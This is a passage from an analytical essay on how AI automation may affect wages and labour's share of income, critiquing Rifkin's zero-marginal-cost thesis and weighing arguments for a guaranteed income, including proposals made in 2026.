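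How long the difficult tasks take to automate therefore matters a great deal. In a later paper on the same project, Jones and Tonetti (March 2026) estimate that in any given task machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, machines' advantage doubles about every 23 years. Yet the projected gains are modest because the tasks that people still do, known as "weak links", hold back the whole economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports the projections as output 4% higher by 2040 and a possible growth explosion some time after 2100, and attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company heads to weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. This delay benefits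 workers, because scarce human work keeps the labour share up.

### A vanishing share with rising wages

Workers need not become poor even if labour's share of income falls to nearly zero. If output per worker grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, average pay would still rise by two-thirds. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, prove that labour's share can tend to zero while wages rise without limit.

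Their mechanism needs no new technology. It works because an investor can own a thousand machines, while a worker, however well trained, can do only one person's work. As savings build up, capital becomes plentiful relative to people, and wages rise relative to the price of robots. Each rise makes it worthwhile to automate another task, and displaced workers move to sectors where robots are not yet worthwhile. Those sectors keep growing, so wages keep growing, but more slowly than capital income. Because rising wages drive this shift towards capital income, it can happen even where capital and labour are poor substitutes within each industry.

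The result needs several conditions, and the most useful part of the paper is the account of what happens without them. Labour keeps a lasting share of income in any of these cases:

- robots cannot be made almost entirely by machines and other robots;
- some sectors can never do without people;
- workers can go on improving within one occupation without limit;
- people spend a growing fraction of their money on things made by people as they get richer.

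Ray and Mookherjee reject the second escape partly by quoting Scott Santens, a basic-income campaigner, on machines' growing abilities, which is weak support for assuming that every task can be automated. The last escape deserves more attention than it gets. Korinek lists work that might stay human even after AGI, including religion, sport, art, human company and the oversight of AI itself. Some of these jobs would survive because buyers want a person to do them, however good the machine. Whether they keep labour's share of income up depends on how much of its money a rich society spends on them, which nobody can measure yet. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models an ageing population, finds a similar but milder effect over a shorter horizon. At its central settings, wages rise while the labour share falls. If AI becomes a perfect substitute for workers, wages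 fall too.

Albrecht replies to Trammell and Patel that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. He sees it reaching that extreme only if machines become perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit relative to labour. In the second case, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value plus the return savers demand, however many machines already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers want 3%, new hardware must keep earning 33% a year indefinitely. Otherwise accumulation stops, with capital's share at perhaps 70% or 80%.

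Albrecht is right that labour's share of income need not fall to zero just because machines can easily replace workers. His argument about obsolescence seems weaker. Hardware loses value because a dollar buys more of it each year, but that also means the next dollar invested can produce more. If a given machine keeps getting cheaper while what it makes keeps its value, the return on new investment will eventually exceed any fixed required rate. His case therefore depends on a shortage of something else, such as land, energy or demand for what machines make. He also writes that labour would become worthless if robots were perfect substitutes for workers, but a worker who can do what a robot does would still earn what the robot costs. Labour's share would vanish because the robots multiply, and pay could be anything from comfortable to tiny.

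### When lower pay means less saving

The optimistic cases so far have all relied on people saving enough to build the machines. *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes an economy where people do not save enough. Programmers write code that does other people's work. Code lasts, so once firms have a large stock of it, they need fewer programmers to add to it. After a boom, programmers' pay falls, and they move into service jobs, where they push wages down.

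In this model, young people save out of their wages and old people spend what they own, so lower pay means less saving. If a worker who saves a fifth of her pay sees it fall from $40,000 to $30,000, she puts aside $6,000 instead of $8,000. The next generation of workers then has less capital to work with, which lowers pay again. After enough rounds, the economy can end up producing less than it did before the machines improved.

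*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) presents a companion model in which this kind of harm is more likely when the saving rate is low, when buyers readily accept robot-made goods in place of human-made ones, and when ordinary equipment matters more to workers' productivity. Small improvements in robots can leave later generations worse off while large ones make them better off, which echoes the warning about so-so technologies. Transfers between generations can make everyone better off.

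How automation affects investment depends on who saves. In *Robots Are Us*, investment comes out of wages, so falling wages leave the economy with too little capital. Trammell and Patel point to evidence that the rich save a larger fraction of their income than the poor. If owners save most of their growing profits, investment continues, and the economy looks more like the one Ray and Mookherjee describe, where machines are plentiful but few people own them, and labour's share of income shrinks.

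### "Technology always creates new jobs"

There is good historical evidence that new tasks can offset the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. Software that replaced clerks, for example, also created work in programming, app design and computer security. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, new tasks raised demand for labour by almost exactly as much as displacement reduced it.

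Workers' share of income generally holds steady under automation only if three conditions are met. New technology must create new tasks as well as automate old ones, people must be more cost-effective than machines at the new tasks, and those tasks must arrive fast enough. The theory guarantees none of these conditions. In the same estimates for 1987 to 2017, automation displaced labor from existing tasks at twice the rate that new tasks reinstated it.

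Some argue that the shift of income from wages to owners corrects itself, because when automation makes labour cheap, firms gain less from replacing people and more from inventing work for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo build this response into some of their models. Ray and Mookherjee tested a similar idea by assuming that technology could improve people, machines and robots equally easily. Innovation did not end up favouring people, because by then capital did most of the production, so most of the reward for innovation came from improving capital.

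AI threatens the second requirement most. A power loom could not learn to repair looms, so people had time to settle into the repair jobs it created. Software that learns may pick up a new task almost as soon as people have defined it and done it a few thousand times. If so, new tasks would keep appearing but employ people only briefly.

### "Comparative advantage guarantees work"

Ricardo explained why two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Many economists apply this idea to automation and argue that, however good AI becomes, people will still have work in whatever they are least bad at compared with machines.

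Suppose an AI can draft 100 contracts or teach 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. The person is worse at both, but if AI time is limited, each lesson she teaches frees three minutes of it, enough for five more contracts. Somebody will therefore want to hire her to teach, however much better the AI gets, so long as its advantage is bigger in one task than in the other.

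The argument shows that she can sell her work, but not that she can live on the pay. Unless a buyer wants a human teacher, nobody will pay her more for an hour's lesson than the cost of the three minutes of AI time that could replace it. She can earn up to $20 an hour if AI time costs $400 an hour, but at most $1 if it costs $20. Her pay therefore depends on the price of machine time, which stays high only while chips, electricity or something else the machines need is scarce. The shortages Albrecht describes would help her, but she could not make a living if labour became reproducible, as Korinek describes.

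Hiring someone also has costs beyond her wage, including supervision, workspace and her mistakes. When these exceed the value of her work, she won't have a job, even though she has a comparative advantage. A minimum wage above $1 would have the same result. How well off she is also depends on what she has to buy, because the machines that lower her pay would also make many goods cheaper, though probably not the land under her home.

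## What happens when one more unit costs almost nothing

People could manage on low pay if most of what they bought were nearly free. Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and work who has advised the European Union, argued in his 2014 book *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* that capitalism is moving in that direction. He expected competition to push the cost of producing one more unit towards zero, and prices and profits to fall with it. He thought much of economic life would happen outside the market by about 2050.

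### Rifkin's nearly free economy

Rifkin's "The Rise of Anti-Capitalism" (*New York Times*, March 2014) describes a paradox. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make each unit can undercut its rivals, who then have to cut their costs too. But if technology keeps lowering the cost of an extra unit until it is close to zero, competition pushes the price close to zero as well, leaving the owners no profit.

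His first example is Napster, a service that from 1999 let millions of people copy music from one another without paying the record companies. He expected physical goods to follow because of the Internet of Things, a network of sensors on machines, buildings, vehicles and power lines that lets people run them more efficiently. A household with solar panels pays almost nothing for its next unit of electricity and could share the surplus with neighbours. Hobbyists were already making objects on 3-D printers from recycled plastic.

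Economists object that nobody would invent anything if everything were free. Rifkin (2014), in *The End of the Capitalist Era, and What Comes Next*, replies that millions of people already create software, videos and lessons without expecting to profit. They do, but most of them need another source of income, so his reply depends on income that his prediction puts in doubt. He concedes that the signs of change are "still soft and largely anecdotal", and that some goods will stay expensive enough for markets to supply them.

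The same technology replaces workers. In an excerpt from the book, Rifkin (2014) predicts one last surge of jobs while people build the new energy, transport and communication networks. After that, small groups of technicians would supervise most production, and everyone else would move to what he calls the collaborative commons, made up of non-profits, cooperatives and people who make and share things. According to strategy+business' *The End of Work, Revisited*, the growth of non-profits had made him more hopeful than he was in the 1990s. Non-profit revenue in the United States rose 41% after inflation between 2000 and 2010, while GDP rose 16.4%.

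In the international study Rifkin cites, non-profits get about half of their revenue from fees, 36% from governments and 14% from donors. Rifkin uses these figures to show that non-profits do not depend mainly on the state. But customers need money to pay fees, so if wages disappeared, much of the fee revenue would too. Non-profits also include hospitals and universities, so some of their growth may come from bigger bills.

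### Pay in return for service

Rifkin had proposed a way to support people without wages twenty years earlier, in *The End of Work* (1995). According to an advance review in Publishers Weekly (1994), he wanted the government to replace welfare with a "social wage" for people who worked for community organisations. The money would come from a smaller military budget and a value-added tax (a sales tax that firms pay at each stage of production) on nonessential goods and services.

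In *Choosing Our Future*, Rifkin (1995) pictured the result in 2045. Fewer than a fifth of adults work full time, and most Americans live on vouchers from their local government, earned through community service such as looking after children, maintaining parks or teaching adults. In Harris's interview *Jeremy Rifkin*, held soon after the 1996 presidential election, he said the voucher should go to young people who compete for and win a job at a non-profit. He also wanted to share out the remaining paid work. His late-1990s paper *Work, Social Capital, and the Rebirth of the Civil Society* called for a 30-hour week by 2005.

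The March 2014 article does not propose any payment. That month a listener to The Diane Rehm Show (2014), an American radio programme, asked Rifkin whether he supported guaranteed jobs or a basic income, so that people could buy the essentials that were not free. He endorsed neither, and said that building the new networks would create hundreds of millions of jobs over about 30 years, that non-profits would then provide the work, and that people who made and shared more for themselves would need less income.

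Rifkin was blunter in Deutsche Telekom's *Interview with Jeremy Rifkin*. Asked about an unconditional basic income, he said that the idea of a guaranteed income came from *The End of Work*, although Friedman's version was more than thirty years older. He added, "We are not just going to pay people to do nothing." His proposal was therefore closer to a public jobs programme run through non-profits, and it was not a UBI because the pay depends on the service.

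His 1995 scheme for raising the money also fits badly with his 2014 prediction. A 10% tax on a program that sells for $30 raises $3, but if the price falls to a cent, the tax raises a tenth of a cent.

### Why the price does not stay at a cent

Economists had already studied this problem and reached a different conclusion. DeLong and Summers (2001) presented *The 'New Economy'* at a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City conference. Bradford DeLong teaches at Berkeley, and Lawrence Summers had been US Treasury secretary until that January.

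Software, drugs and recordings cost a great deal to create and very little to copy. Economists usually want the price of a good to equal its marginal cost, because then everyone who values it above that cost can buy it. But a firm that charges only the marginal cost never recovers what it spent creating the product. DeLong and Summers conclude that an industry like this "tends to monopoly". By their rule of thumb, the leader makes a fortune, the runner-up breaks even and everyone else soon goes bankrupt.

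Suppose two firms each spend $100 million developing similar programs, and each copy then costs a cent to make. One firm has eight million customers and the other has two million. Including development, the average cost per copy is about $12.51 for the larger firm and $50.01 for the smaller. If both charge $20, the larger firm makes about $60 million and the smaller loses about $60 million.

The rival could try to win customers by cutting its price. Because it has already spent the development money, it would rather sell a copy for a dollar than not sell it. The leader has the same reason to match each cut, so a price war can push the price towards a cent, as Rifkin expects. But then both firms lose almost everything they invested. One will probably quit, and the survivor can raise its price again. A firm that foresees this may never enter the market.

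Rifkin told the magazine Prospect in 2014 that Summers had seen in the paper that marginal costs were heading towards zero and that profits would vanish, but could not imagine an alternative to capitalism. DeLong and Summers did write that they did not know what would replace "the competitive paradigm", meaning the economist's model of many small firms selling at marginal cost, which they thought would describe the new industries badly. But they expected temporary monopoly profits to keep private firms innovating, and did not predict that profits would disappear because goods became free.

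### Who gains from a one-cent copy

To see how the gains divide, suppose a program costs $100 million to develop and a cent to copy. Ten million people could use it. The value they put on it is spread evenly from nothing to $60, so half would pay at least $30 and a third at least $40. A buyer gains the difference between what the program is worth to her and what she pays.

| Price | Copies sold | Owner's profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
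|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition drives it to $0.01 | 10.0 million | −$100 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Just enough to break even: $12.69 | 7.9 million | $0 | $186 million | $186 million |
| Most profitable for a monopoly: $30 | 5.0 million | $50 million | $75 million | $125 million |

The one-cent price does the most good, but no firm would develop the program if it expected to sell at that price. At $30, five million people go without the program, though supplying it would cost one cent per person. Compared with the break-even price, the monopoly price leaves buyers $111 million worse off and owners $50 million better off, a net loss of $61 million.

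The example also shows how income can move from wages to owners without any machine taking over a task. Suppose the whole $100 million is programmers' pay. At the break-even price, practically all the revenue goes to wages. At the monopoly price, wages are two-thirds of the $150 million in revenue. If the number of possible users then doubles, the firm sells ten million copies at $30 and takes in $300 million. It needs no additional programmers, so wages fall to a third of revenue, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

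Some of that profit may have been needed to get the program made at all. A firm that expects two of its three $100 million projects to fail completely needs a $200 million profit on the third to break even. Economic rent is only the return above what was needed to prompt the investment, and an outsider who sees one hit product cannot easily tell how much of its profit is rent.

### Making money from free things

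Sellers can also keep their revenue while giving more people access by charging customers different prices. DeLong and Summers recommend this for medicines, so that people in rich countries cover the research and people in poor countries pay little more than the cost of making the drug. Suppose the software firm could charge $40 to everyone who values the program at $40 or more, and $20 to everyone who values it at between $20 and $40. It would sell 6.7 million copies instead of 5 million, and its profit would double to $100 million. Buyers as a group would gain $67 million, slightly less than when everyone paid $30, so the owners would receive all of the overall improvement and a little more.

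Another way is to sell a bundle. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* of the paper, the economist Robert Hall objected that DeLong and Summers had oversimplified, because firms often charge one fee and then let customers use anything in the bundle at no extra cost. Film and music subscriptions work like this today. Summers replied that someone still has to pay the cost of creation, so the fee for the bundle will exclude some people.

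A seller can even charge users nothing. DeLong and Froomkin (1999), in *Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy*, recall that American television stations could not stop anyone with an aerial from watching, so they sold the viewers' attention to advertisers. Google does something similar. On The Diane Rehm Show, Rifkin said that Google had taken in $50 billion the year before and handled 67% of American searches and over 90% of European ones. He asked whether it and other internet companies were new global monopolies that governments should regulate like utilities. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because searches were already free to users and Google was enormous.

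DeLong and Froomkin also explain Napster better, by separating the cost of another copy from excludability, the seller's ability to keep out people who do not pay. Record companies lost money because they could no longer keep those people out. Streaming services later brought paying customers back, although another play still costs very little. Low marginal cost leads to low prices only when someone else can supply the copy, whether a competitor, a volunteer or a pirate.

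### Profits and prices since 2014

In the book, Rifkin wrote that corporate profits were "beginning to dry up". In a review for Fortune, *Is capitalism driving itself out of business?*, Olster (2014) answered that American profits were rising, both in dollars and as a share of national income.

Corporate profits have since reached new records. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax profits at 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000. According to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), corporate earnings grew 23% over the year to that quarter, while GDP grew 6% before adjusting for inflation.

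These figures are also evidence against one of DeLong and Summers' forecasts. They expected online price comparison to wear away most firms' market power, so that "Consumers will gain and shareholders will lose." They thought only the few firms with huge economies of scale would escape.

Goods that cost nothing to copy don't explain the whole rise in profits. From 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, GDP grew 53.5% before adjusting for inflation. Baker reports that over the same period profits rose 270% in information and 292% in chemicals, which consists largely of drugs. Both increases fit the monopoly account, but profits rose 590% in fossil fuels, where another barrel is costly to produce.

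In fairness, Rifkin was describing 2050, and monopolies may prove short-lived. In the Kansas City discussion, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that firms in such industries compete by making the leader's product obsolete. But a new leader can charge monopoly prices too, and Rifkin will be right only if the trend in profits reverses.

The record on prices is mixed, but some goods have become much cheaper. DeLong recalled that an Encyclopaedia Britannica cost about $1,800 in the mid-1980s, and by 2001 anyone with an internet connection could find as much information for free. National accounts mostly miss gains like this, so people can be better off than their measured income suggests. Rifkin told The Diane Rehm Show that the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen from $66 in the 1970s to 66 cents.

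The largest household bills have not fallen in the same way. In the official consumer price index, American rents rose by about half between 2014 and 2024, while prices as a whole rose by about a third. Land is the main obstacle to lower rents, because nobody can make more of it where people want to live. If every tenant's phone bill fell by $100 a month, tenants competing for the same flats could end up paying some of the saving in rent.

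Energy differs because sunlight is free. But when Rifkin said so on the radio, Rehm pointed out that the owners had paid for the panels. Batteries and power lines also cost money, and tenants have no roof of their own for panels.

The marginal cost of care may never fall close to zero, because one person can look after only a few small children at a time. Work that is hard to automate also tends to get more expensive as other things get cheaper. Rifkin himself relies on this limit to automation when he says machines cannot do the jobs he expects non-profits to offer. A caller to the same programme, a lawyer in Washington, said childcare had once taken more than half of her income.

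Even digital equipment does not always get cheaper. In 2026, demand from AI data centres pushed up the price of memory chips, which made phones more expensive.

A memory factory has the cost structure Rifkin describes, with a huge upfront cost and a small cost for each extra chip. But an extra chip costs little to make only while the factory has spare capacity. Once the factory is full, making a chip for a phone means making one fewer for a data centre, so the phone maker has to match what the data centre would pay. This can make phones and computers more expensive, and free online services are of little use to someone who cannot afford either.

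### How much income would be enough

How falling marginal costs affect the case for a guaranteed income depends on who gets the savings. If prices fall, a given payment buys more and the state can pay less, but if sellers hold prices up, the payment buys no more than before and the owners keep the gain.

Even in the first case, people cannot save more than they used to spend on the goods that became cheap. DeLong and Summers cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the real price of artificial light had fallen a thousandfold in two centuries. A middle-class city household in America spent perhaps 4% of its income on light in 1800. If light had become free, the household would have saved only that 4%, apart from the benefit of using extra light.

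Someone living on a guaranteed income of $12,000 a year might spend $5,400 on rent, $1,200 on phone service, software and entertainment, and $5,400 on everything else. If the $1,200 of digital goods became free, she could live just as well on $10,800. If her rent then rose 25%, or $1,350, she would need $12,150, more than her original income.

Krugman wanted taxes on profits and investment income to pay for much of a minimum income. If Rifkin were right about profits, there would be little of that income to tax, and the state would have to raise the money elsewhere. If monopolies prevail, people need more help, but there is also more profit to pay for it. The evidence since 2014 looks more like the second case, though a good deal of the profit comes from industries that don't rely on cheap copying.

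A monopoly price is a poor reason to choose cash over other remedies. If the government gave everyone money, the program in the example would still cost about $30, and some of the cash would go to its owner. DeLong and Summers mention another remedy, in which the government buys a patent and places it in the public domain, as France did with the first photographic patents. Suppose the state bought the program for $150 million, the revenue the monopolist would have collected, and let everyone copy it. The developer would still make a $50 million profit. Users would gain $300 million, or $150 million after the taxes that fund the purchase, which is twice what buyers gain under the monopoly. Officials would have to decide which inventions to buy and at what price. DeLong and Summers doubt that they would choose well, and point to work by the economist Michael Kremer on using auctions to set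 the price.

None of these remedies would help much with rent or childcare. People who lost their wages would still need money for both, however cheap software became.

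## The case for a guaranteed income

Supporters of a guaranteed income give several reasons for it, and only some depend on machines taking most jobs. This matters because people have predicted the end of work before and been wrong.

### The 1964 memorandum

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 26 people, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum in March of that year. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, whose writing had drawn attention to American poverty. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to make output almost unlimited while needing less and less labour. But most people got their money from jobs, so as jobs disappeared, they would be unable to buy what the machines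 could make. The committee wanted the state to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right".

In support, the members noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before, yet unemployment had not fallen below 5.5%. They thought 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count, which left out those who had stopped looking. They credited private firms' own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. They warned that private firms might create almost no jobs once machines reached the service industries.

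The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution later printed the White House's polite reply, in which an aide pointed out that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Johnson (1964) had proposed it in *Letter to the President of the Senate* on 9 March, nearly two weeks before the committee wrote to him.

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther, rejected the idea that the country would soon produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. It blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand, and calculated that output growth only 0.4 of a percentage point a year faster would have kept unemployment from rising. Later events supported this view. Unemployment fell from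 5.4% to about 4% after the tax cuts of 1964, as military spending on Vietnam grew. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, puts it at 3.8% in the month the commission reported. Private employers outside farming added almost ten million jobs between 1964 and 1970.

The commissioners still suggested that Congress study an income floor, through a "minimum income allowance" or negative income tax estimated to cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. Nearly 35 million Americans were poor. About half of them lived in households whose breadwinner worked full time, and fewer than a quarter received any public assistance. Higher productivity had made it affordable to help them. "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change," the commissioners wrote.

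### No proof of cause, no work history

Some supporters now make a case for a guaranteed income that doesn't depend on automation. The Aspen Institute, an American think tank, considers fears of a robot apocalypse overblown but finds universal cash promising "regardless of robots", because so many existing jobs are badly paid and unsafe and give workers little power.

The premise of this argument is that a person who loses her income needs money whatever the cause. The cause is also hard to establish. The 1966 commissioners explained that technology helps determine which workers lose their jobs, while total spending in the economy mostly determines how many do and how long they stay unemployed. Suppose a bank lays off a clerk because of both new software and a recession. Officials running a scheme for victims of automation would have to decide whether her layoff counted, but she would receive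 a guaranteed income without that decision.

A second premise is that support should not depend on having held a job. Unemployment insurance pays former employees according to their past wages, so it does nothing for a graduate whom no firm hires because software now does the junior work. Krugman estimates that AI investment could employ ten million fewer workers than the same money spent elsewhere, but nobody can prove that a particular graduate would have had one of those jobs. Hern extends the argument to people who raise children or care for relatives without pay, whose work a universal payment would recognise.

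Both arguments are stronger against unemployment insurance than against ordinary welfare, which also helps people who have never worked, whatever the reason for their poverty. Supporters of a guaranteed income have to object instead that welfare misses many people and cuts benefits for those who find work. In 1966, American public assistance generally fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned.

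### Keeping up consumer demand

The best-known economic argument comes from *Rise of the Robots* (2015) by Martin Ford, an American writer on automation. Ford argues that businesses sell mainly to people who live on wages, so if machines take over the work, these customers will lose their incomes and the economy will need another way to get money to them. The 1964 committee had described the unemployed as "minimum consumers" whose lack of money cost other workers their jobs. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, who hopes AI executives will accept redistribution when they realise how much they need customers with money.

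Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call Ford's argument a fallacy for two reasons. First, the buyers of what the economy produces need not be households, because firms could spend everything on machines that make more machines. Second, households can spend income from shares, land or the state as well as wages. The second reason is a weak objection, since Ford's remedy is to give people income other than wages. The first shows that an economy could run without ordinary consumers, but those people would still need an income.

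Reich's appeal to executives' self-interest is weaker still, because paying for her own customers does not make an owner richer. Suppose the state taxes her $100 and gives the money to people who spend it all on her goods, which cost her $60 to make. She gets her $100 back but has spent $60 on the goods, so she is $60 worse off than if she had paid no tax and made nothing.

In a slump, when factories and workers are idle, extra spending can raise output, as it did after 1964, though that increase came mostly from tax cuts and government spending. The demand argument supports getting money quickly to people who will spend it, and a permanent payment to everyone is only one way to do that.

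### The power to refuse a job

People accept low pay and bad conditions partly because they cannot afford to refuse, and a guaranteed income would make refusing easier. Korinek and Juelfs prove a version of this argument. When people have more income that doesn't depend on work, they choose to work fewer hours, and employers competing for scarcer labour have to pay more. Better-off workers also care more about working conditions, so employers have to improve those too. A wage subsidy doesn't help people refuse a job because it goes only to those who take one, and American unemployment insurance generally excludes people who quit without good cause.

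The proof assumes a fixed number of machines. If firms can buy more, the machine's cost caps the wage, as it did for the teacher competing with AI. A cashier can't bargain for $15 an hour when a self-service till costs $12 an hour, however secure her income. Bargaining power therefore helps most in work that machines do badly, such as looking after frail people. Where automation is most advanced, a guaranteed income may do nothing for a worker's pay, but it helps her because she can live without the job.

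### An inheritance

The pamphleteer Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed compensation to people without land. He proposed paying every person a lump sum on reaching adulthood. Modern supporters extend his premise from land to knowledge, roads and institutions. They argue that people alive today inherited most of what makes their work productive, so nobody can claim to have earned all of the proceeds. AI is a clear example, because companies train language models on text that millions of other people wrote. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), published on BIEN's site, calls for a fairer distribution of "the wealth we collectively help create".

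The inheritance argument gives the best reason to pay everyone, including the rich, because an heir does not lose her share by earning a good salary. But it does not settle how large the share should be or whether people should receive it as cash, company stock or better schools.

It is also hard to see why the inheritance should be shared only within one country. Korinek and Juelfs accept that a truly universal basic income would have to include everyone in the world. They calculate that paying $100 a year to each of the 7.9 billion people alive at the time would have cost $790 billion, almost exactly what the world's ten most profitable companies earned in 2021.

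### Insurance against a future nobody can forecast

Under the insurance argument, the failure of past forecasts is a reason to act. The premise is that people would buy insurance against their work losing its value if they could, but no company sells it, so only the state can provide it. Many families also have little wealth to fall back on. Korinek and Juelfs note that the typical American family's net worth covers only about two years of income, and that 47% of families own no shares, even indirectly.

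The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses to explain why earlier false alarms about automation are poor reassurance. As an essay in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, retells it, horses kept their jobs after the telegraph and the railway arrived, and the United States still had about twenty million of them in 1915. By 1959, after the internal combustion engine had spread, it had four and a half million. People can learn new trades and horses could not, so the comparison doesn't show that workers will go the same way, but it does show that surviving several waves of technology doesn't guarantee surviving the next. The essay also describes how Lawrence Summers came to take the worry about automation seriously. In the 1960s one American man in 20 aged between 25 and 54 was out of work, and by the time Summers spoke about it, three in 20 were.

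Korinek and Juelfs propose to start a small universal basic income now and let it grow in step with the part of national income that does not go to labour. In 2024, about $9.2 trillion of American national income, or 38%, did not go to employees' pay. If the state paid out 1% of that sum, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $270 a year. If national income then doubled and the non-labour share rose to 70%, the same 1% would come to about $1,000 a year each.

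Such a rule can be adopted without first settling whether AI will destroy jobs, because the payment stays small if it does not. But a payment of $270 does almost nothing for people who lose their work in the early years.

### When to make work a condition

Rifkin wanted people to earn their support through community service, and many others have proposed something similar. Korinek and Juelfs examine when such a requirement makes people better off. In their model, a person decides whether to work by weighing the pay and her enjoyment of the job against the free time she would lose. If machines have cut the pay for an hour's work to $2 and she values an hour of free time at $10, she will choose to work only if she values her enjoyment of the job at more than $8 an hour.

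| Job | Pay | Enjoyment she counts | Benefits she does not count | Her own choice | Better choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | $2 | $0 | $0 | Free time | Free time |
| A job she loves | $2 | $9 | $0 | Work | Work |
| Useful to her neighbours | $2 | $3 | $7 | Free time | Work |

In the dull job, a work requirement would waste $8 of her time for every hour she worked. She would do the job she loves without being required to. Pushing her into work helps only in the last row, where she ignores $7 of benefits when she decides. Those benefits may go to other people, such as colleagues who value her company or a society that is more stable when people are busy. Or they may go to her without her realising it, for example if she is lonely and would be happier with a daily routine but does not expect to be.

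The best subsidy for an hour of work equals the benefits that people leave out of their own decisions about working, here $7. If work instead does harm that they leave out, for instance by crowding the roads or intensifying competition for status, the best policy is a tax. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that once labour has lost its economic value, only such uncounted benefits justify making payments conditional on work.

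The size of those benefits is an empirical question that the result does not settle. Korinek and Juelfs cite a review of research that links job loss to worse mental and physical health, family breakdown and poorer schooling for the children of those affected. But they also cite the finding that retirement makes people happier on average, and suggest that much of the harm from job loss comes from social attitudes to joblessness. In the long run, they expect people to find better sources of routine and company than compulsory jobs. That is a conjecture, and the comparison with retirement favors it, since retired people usually have pensions and friends who are free in the daytime.

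The result may also not apply to the present economy, because the idealised model leaves out taxes on earnings. Someone who earns $40,000 and pays 30% of it in tax costs the treasury $12,000 a year when she stops working, and she has no reason to count that loss. The lost tax shrinks as wages fall, so the argument against work conditions gets stronger. Korinek and Juelfs want governments to remove the conditions now, in preparation. The finance scholar Charoenwong points out in *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"* that their conclusion also depends on maximising total welfare. Someone who thinks people owe a contribution in return for support would not accept that goal.

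### Supporters in 2026

Elon Musk wants payments larger than a basic income. In April he wrote that a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (Colliander, *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, 2026). He argues that AI and robots would raise output enough to prevent inflation (Mullick, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*, 2026).

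This could work only if output rose first. Paying every American $3,000 a month would cost about $12 trillion a year, half of 2024 national income. If the state created the money instead of raising it in taxes, output would have to grow by about half before people could spend it all at today's prices. Musk's forecast also varies. Knight quotes him as expecting work to become optional in less than 20 years, but Kanchwala reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (2026) that after a White House meeting in September, Musk said jobs would evolve and not disappear.

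Other well-known supporters, including Khosla and Hinton, ask for less. Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI. Hinton told the BBC in 2024 that he had recommended a UBI to British officials because he expected the rich to get the money made from AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently cuts the demand for labour. Sam Altman of OpenAI now wants citizens to own a stake in AI as well.

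Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, long cautious about a universal basic income, now thinks the question deserves serious consideration. Karsten Wildberger, his digital minister, went further and suggested that an unconditional income could cushion the disruption from automation.

Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs in the country over 15 years, less than 2% of the total, and a similar number of new ones to appear. The worry is about people who cannot move from the lost jobs to the new ones. Mureithi agrees with the campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen that people should have a secure income before a crisis in the labour market. BIEN publishes such articles as their authors' own views, but many of its members supported an unconditional income long before the AI boom.

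AI executives gain from dramatic forecasts because customers and investors will pay more for software they believe can replace staff. A promise of cheques may also calm the public those forecasts frighten. Mureithi warns that a guaranteed payment could become a "convenient way for powerful companies to secure public acceptance" while a few owners keep the gains. These interests are a good reason to discount the companies' predictions, but they do not weaken Paine's argument or the insurance argument. An executive's support for a guaranteed income is more credible if it includes an offer to help fund it, because federal cheques cost AI companies nothing unless the state taxes those companies to pay for them. Amodei names taxes on the relevant companies and on capital gains as possible sources of money.

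### "It pays people who do not need it"

The newspaper columnist Eduardo Porter, whom the Commonweal essay discusses, asked why a basic income should be universal when the state could help only the needy. Hern, who supports a basic income, accepts that giving money to people who do not need it is a real cost. Part of the answer is that the rich can pay more in extra tax than they receive, as in Mankiw's example. Another part is that officials make mistakes when they decide who is needy, and in the 1960s such mistakes left poor Americans without public assistance.

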